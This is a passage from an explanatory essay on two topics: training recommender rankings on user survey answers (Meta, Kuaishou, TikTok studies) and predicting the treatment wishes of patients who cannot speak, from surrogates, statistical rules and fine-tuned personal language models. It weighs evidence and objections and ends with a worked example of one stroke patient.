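This happens because readers answer according to their own preferences. They tend to reject tweets from the other side, which are likely to include most of the attacks on their own side, and they have less reason to reject attacks on their opponents. Suppose that, of 20 tweets, two attack the reader's side, four attack the other side and 14 contain no hostility, and the reader wants all except the two that attack their own side. Ten tweets picked at random from the 20 would contain, on average, one attack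 on the reader's side and two on the other. Ten picked at random from the 18 that the reader wants would contain no attacks on the reader's side and an average of 2.2 on the other.

Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties against tweets hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. In the example, it would remove all four attacks on the other side, because the 14 harmless tweets can fill the ten places. But this rule adds a judgement about what is good for society, which cannot come from surveying what each reader wants.

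The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, and the engagement algorithm had selected roughly half of them. With a larger pool, a platform might find civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking systems that learn from survey answers

Platforms can ask about only a small fraction of what people see. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views and gets a reply less than 2% of the time (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train a model to predict the answer and use its predictions to help rank videos.

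In January 2026, Meta described such a model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The company asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond. A small model then learns to predict the answers from the main ranking system's existing predictions and some additional features. It predicted 71.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rule of thumb. When it predicted that a video matched a person's interests, it was right 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3%.

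The earlier rule was a weak baseline. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched people's interests, so answering "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time. The survey-trained model is right about ten percentage points more often than that.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026). They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether each person's answer helped predict if they would come back the next day. A model using people's past and current activity was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer raised this to 83%. In separate samples, neither the question about matching interests nor one about whether the video was worth the person's time improved the prediction significantly.

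One direct answer can be especially useful when behaviour is sparse. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, a smaller gain, but accuracy can mislead when most people do the same thing. A better measure is how often the model gives a higher score to someone who returned than to someone who did not, where guessing would achieve 50%. This rose from 63% to 70% for people with little history, and from 83% to 86% for everyone. Among those with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

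However, these gains come from knowing a person's actual answer, and a ranking system usually has only a prediction of it. One platform told the workshop that its predictions correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Meta lists sparse user histories among the problems it has yet to solve for Reels.

All three teams tested their systems on real users by giving some of them the new ranking and comparing them with the rest:

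| | Meta, Facebook Reels | Bakhshi and colleagues | Li and colleagues, Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it match your interests? | Will you return for more like this? | Are you satisfied? |
| Scale of the test | More than 10 million users | 14 days | 7 days, 5.1% of main traffic |
| Retention | Improved, no figure published | Sessions per user up 0.03% | Seven-day measure up 0.04% |
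| Survey answers | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% | None published | Satisfied up 0.5–0.9%, dissatisfied down 0.7–1.1% |
| Other results | Total engagement up 5.2% | Reported content down 1.36% | Watch time up 0.5–0.6% |

### Retention and welfare

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they did "not know of any clear public evidence" on whether item-level surveys, which ask about one post or video, improve retention. But five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used these surveys, and several had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention.

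There is now some evidence, though the effects are small and the tests short. An increase of 0.03% means about one extra session for every 3,300, and the 95% interval runs from 0.004% to 0.056%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users. The longest-term result comes from TikTok, where *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) attributes a 0.01% rise in long-term retention to improvements in a survey model. All of these companies tested their own products and chose which results to publish, so there may be unpublished failures.

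Results from two weeks can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, demoting tabloid-style videos reduced viewing for the first few weeks but had increased it by the third month.

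Even a large and lasting rise in retention would not show that people were better off. Someone who wishes they could stop watching videos at night may truthfully say they are "very likely" to return. A route assistant that taught drivers a good way to work would get fewer visits because they would no longer need directions. Asking about return visits directly measures the company's goal, but it is only an indirect measure of the user's.

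Companies can ask about well-being itself, but changes to ranking have usually moved such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, which is easy for a large platform but impossible for a small one. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, after changing its ranking to promote "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general well-being.

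### How to ask, sample and check

The question should describe what the designer wants the assistant to provide. For the route planner, it might be "Knowing how the trip went, would you want this route again?", with the options yes, no and can't tell. The last option is there so that people don't have to guess, and Kuaishou offers an "uncertain" option for the same reason. If the designer prefers a five-point scale, most of the options should be positive, because several platforms found that people rarely choose anything below four. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

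A few drivers should think aloud while answering a draft of the survey, as eight people did for Bakhshi and colleagues. The designer should then finalise the wording before looking at the results. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers agree best with their own measures of content. A question chosen that way can't provide independent support for those measures. Cunningham also notes that people often rate misinformation as "informative", so a survey is a poor guide to anything its respondents can't judge.

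The assistant should pick trips for the survey at random before they begin, and include those where the driver ignores the suggestion. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it never asks about videos they reject immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos in their survey.

Some drivers will still not answer. Suppose the assistant asks 1,000 commuters and 1,000 holidaymakers whether they liked the route. Only 100 commuters reply, 40% of whom liked it, and 300 holidaymakers reply, 80% of whom did. The raw average is 70%. Counting each commuter's answer ten times and each holidaymaker's 3.3 times, so that each group counts according to its true size, gives 60%. TikTok weights answers in this way, using a model that predicts each user's chance of replying. Among the quarter of users least likely to reply, the weighting raised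 the satisfaction model's score for ranking answers from 71% to 86%, on the same scale as the retention figures above.

Even that test includes only reluctant users who did reply. Weighting works if commuters who answer resemble those who don't, but not if the unhappy ones are too angry to reply. To check, the designer can try harder to reach a random sample of those who didn't answer, perhaps with a small payment. If their answers differ from those of similar commuters who replied at once, weighting is not enough.

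The designer should check the fitted model's predictions against answers kept out of training, separately for each type of road and trip and for drivers with few trips. With 200 answers in a group, the estimated share of drivers who liked their route has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The designer can also look for cases where behaviour and answers disagree. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) does this for videos by measuring how far a ranking based on behavioural signals differs from one based on questionnaire answers.

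The designer also needs new answers after launch. Once the assistant favours the suggestions with the highest predicted answers, it will tend to pick ones the model overrates, and the designer cannot detect this from answers collected before launch.

The same behaviour can also come to mean something different. Milli and colleagues give the example of Twitter videos, which began to play automatically, presumably making "watching" one weaker evidence of interest. If the route app starts to reroute drivers without asking, following its route will be weaker evidence of what they like. Any such change calls for new questions. Between changes, a small, steady sample of answers is enough to detect gradual drift.

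Frequent requests soon stop getting answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that very few readers of an academic news service answered its short weekly surveys, and that the team behind it was considering incentives. The route assistant can ask each driver much less often. If it has 10,000 drivers and a fifth of those asked reply, 2,000 requests a month produce 400 answers, enough for a margin of error of five points, and each driver gets one question every five months.

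The same answers can show how much monitoring the assistant needs. The designer can fit one model that uses full location histories and another that uses only whether drivers followed each suggestion. If both predict the held-out answers equally well, the assistant can stop recording where people go.

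## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot speak

Doctors deciding whether to keep an unconscious patient on a ventilator cannot ask what the patient wants, and they may never learn whether they chose as the patient would have. Such decisions are common. I.M. Matters' *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions…* (2010) describes an American study of 3,746 people who had died aged 60 or over. About 30% had needed a treatment decision near the end of life but could no longer make one.

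Doctors can give a patient who cannot speak the treatment that is clearly better on medical grounds, if there is one. When the choice depends on how the patient weighs length of life against quality of life, they usually turn to a *surrogate*, someone, most often a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. In the United States and many other places, the surrogate should try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. There are four main kinds of evidence about what the patient would have chosen: an advance directive, the relatives' own judgement, statistics on similar people, and the patient's records and writings.

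### Advance directives

Most people never record their treatment wishes in an advance directive, and those who do cannot foresee every situation. For example, a refusal of life support "in a permanent coma" gives little guidance when doctors see a small chance that the patient will wake.

Directives also go out of date. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that clinicians often cannot obtain forms completed elsewhere and that many people do not know they can revise theirs. In the American study, most patients with a directive received the care it specified, but that finding relies on what relatives reported after the patient died. A study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* compared patients' expressed wishes with the orders in their medical records and found that the two agreed only 30.2% of the time.

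People deciding for a patient may not follow even a clear directive. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 6,000 people judged invented cases of an unconscious 85-year-old. They endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% of cases with it. When the patient had a directive requesting treatment, dementia still lowered support by 18.6 percentage points. The cases did not specify how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so some respondents may have assumed a worse prognosis for patients with dementia. Others may have substituted their own view of life with dementia for the patient's.

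### How accurately relatives predict

To measure relatives' accuracy, researchers ask people whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, then ask a relative to predict the answer. One scenario describes a patient who has spent months in a coma after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and asks whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stops. A systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

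The patients' answers were hypothetical, so they may have the same bias as other answers about imagined choices. Surrogates at a real bedside may also be right less than 68% of the time, because they are frightened, grieving and rushed.

A coin toss is too easy a comparison for surrogates when most patients want the same thing. A 2013 study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a drug that dissolves clots. Surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' answers correctly, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for one about joining a clinical trial. Surrogates can therefore score highly because a treatment is popular, even if they don't know what the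 individual patient wants.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that relatives also find it hard to put their own wishes aside. In the study of invented cases, people who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for someone else. A doctor can allow for this by asking relatives what they would want for themselves before asking what the patient would want.

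Evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment wishes beforehand helps surrogates predict patients' choices. The 2006 review found that neither prior discussion nor letting patients choose their own surrogate improved accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to say they did not know, which would leave them more confident but no more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports more hopeful findings. Median accuracy across the studies it reviews was 71%, and in one study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy on average. In another, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. Conversations may help when they are structured and specific, but these studies are too small to be conclusive.

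### Statistics on similar patients

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested whether a crude rule could predict patients' treatment choices as well as people who knew them could. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. When a scenario gave no percentages, the researchers relied on whether it described the outlook positively or negatively.

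The rule correctly predicted 78.5% of patients' answers, and surrogates correctly predicted 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the team had to leave out scenarios the rule did not cover, and many of the remaining ones were easier.

Equal average accuracy can hide large differences for individual patients. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is right about all of them but wrong about anyone who would want to continue, just as pooled data give wrong predictions for a driver with unusual tastes. A relative who knows that the patient is in that minority has information the rule cannot provide.

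In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined *patient preference predictor*, which would use large surveys to link treatment choices with characteristics such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (September 2025) presented the first machine-learning version, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time.

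The comparison with partners is the strongest part of this result, because both sets of predictions were about the same people's answers. The 70.6% accuracy is harder to interpret on its own. If 65% of participants had wanted resuscitation, for example, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been 65% accurate. The study also covers only one yes-or-no question.

### A predictor built from one patient's words

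Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor that learns mainly from the patient. A developer would take a general language model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on material by or about one person. The material could include:

- emails, blog posts, social media activity and past treatment decisions
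- the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices between options that trade one benefit against another
- relatives' answers about the patient, if the patient's own are missing.

The developer could also train the starting model on population surveys first. To give medical material more influence than, for example, a shopping history, the developer could train the model on it more times. Doctors would then ask the model which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how far the family should be involved.

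Earp and colleagues had not built such a system in 2024, and their prototype was still unfinished in April 2026. The version described in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* learns through structured scenarios, because people's priorities change with context. Several related experiments indicate what to expect.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients modelled on real cancer patients' answers. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 correctly predicted 53% of new choices after seeing five of a patient's answers, 64% after ten and about 70% after 28. However, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* points out that earlier results of around 70% came from patients with similar preferences, so a model could score well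 by learning what the average patient wants.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested individual differences more directly, using people's views on which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions gave little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of that person's new ones, so the decisions contained enough information, but prompting the language models did not extract it. Fine-tuning the language models might work better, but this experiment did not test it.

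Sim and colleagues report the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between 15 people and a GPT-4o agent that they had just trained to make resuscitation decisions for them. This shows that an agent can apply recently stated wishes to five scenarios, but not that it would still be right years later, after the person has had other illnesses.

All of these tests used hypothetical choices, and none used private messages or social media posts, so the claim that such writings reveal treatment preferences remains untested. One reason to doubt it is that the one-hour interviews described earlier did not help a model predict moral choices.

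### Objections to prediction

Some critics argue that respecting a patient takes more than guessing correctly. They say the decision should rest on the patient's own reasons, not on what other people of the same age and religion want. Earp and colleagues answer that a personal predictor uses the patient's own material. They add that a relative who accurately reports a recent conversation with the patient respects the patient's wishes, even without understanding the reasons behind them.

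Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the personal material contains evidence about the decision, the family should read it directly, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that the remark was a joke. If it contains no such evidence, the model relies on patterns learned from other people and presents them in the patient's voice. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

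This argument is convincing for emails but not for every kind of evidence. In the kidney experiment, no single decision made a person's general view explicit, but a model fitted to 20 decisions could extract a pattern. A designer could therefore use a statistical model for answers to trade-off questions and a search tool for writings.

Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know patients' preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, however, a major theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made, although 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

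Using private messages raises a separate problem. A patient who complained to a friend about a nursing home was not writing medical instructions, and giving the message to a hospital breaks the norms under which the patient sent it. Earp and colleagues reply that patients can consent in advance and that the model can run on a local computer. Neither answer covers the friend, whose messages are in the same conversation. For patients who never consented, the 2024 paper lists four options without choosing between them: asking the surrogate, using only public material, going ahead anyway, or not using the predictor.

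Critics also doubt that social media posts reflect what people really value. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues respond that people may also give answers that make them look good in advance care planning. That is true, but someone writing a directive at least knows that it will be used to guide their treatment.

The most difficult objection is that illness changes what people want. Someone who dreads dependence while healthy may later find it bearable, and someone who wanted every treatment may change their mind after a month in intensive care. A model trained on 20 years of emails would learn mostly from the healthy years, because there are more of them. Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could include material from the last few weeks, while an advance directive may be many years old. But a patient may write very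 little in those weeks, when their preferences are most likely to be changing.

Substituted judgment gives priority to the preferences a patient held when last able to decide. Researchers could test predictors against that standard by comparing predictions from older data with what patients say shortly before losing capacity. Asking patients who recover is less conclusive, because the illness may have changed their values.

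### Comparing the sources for one patient

Suppose Ruth, aged 71, has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a severe stroke. Her doctors estimate a 5% chance that she will think clearly and talk to her family again, though even then she would need full-time care. They must decide whether to continue treatment.

| Source | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Directive signed at 62 | Refuses life support in a permanent coma | Stopping, but only if recovery is ruled out |
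| Ruth's daughter | Thinks Ruth would continue, and would do so herself | Continuing, weakly |
| Population rule | The chance of recovery exceeds 1% | Continuing |
| Message sent at 64 | Would rather die than live in a nursing home | Stopping |
| Message sent at 70, after a minor stroke | Minds needing help less than she expected | Continuing |
| Answers to 20 trade-off questions at 70 | Usually refuses treatment that would leave her needing full-time care | Stopping |

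The daughter and the rule both predict that Ruth would continue treatment. If continuing and stopping were equally likely beforehand, each source were right 78% of the time, and their errors were independent, the probability that Ruth would continue would be 93%. But if the daughter is only giving the answer most people would give, her opinion adds no information to the rule's prediction, and the probability stays at 78%.

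Ruth's 20 answers deserve more weight than either. They are her own, recent, and about the outcome she now faces, whereas the rule ignores how much care she would need. The later message is a reason for caution, because tolerating some help after a minor stroke differs from accepting full-time care.

Without those answers, the evidence leans towards continuing. Doctors can also reconsider that choice next week, while stopping will probably end Ruth's life. But each week of treatment may be one she would have refused, so the doctors and her daughter should set a date to decide again.

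Consent given beforehand would change which of these predictions the doctors may use, though not how accurate they are. If Ruth had agreed to it, the doctors could search her messages. Otherwise, they should start with the directive, her medical records and her daughter, and consider the messages only if those sources leave the decision open and the law allows it. Ruth could also have said whose view should prevail in a disagreement. If she wanted her daughter to decide regardless of any prediction, even an accurate one could be used only as advice.

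A predictor may be most useful while the patient can still correct it. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with the idea of using one to draft an advance directive. At 70, Ruth could have read the predicted answers, changed the wrong ones and signed the result, then done the same whenever her health changed. Her doctors would then have had a recent statement from her.
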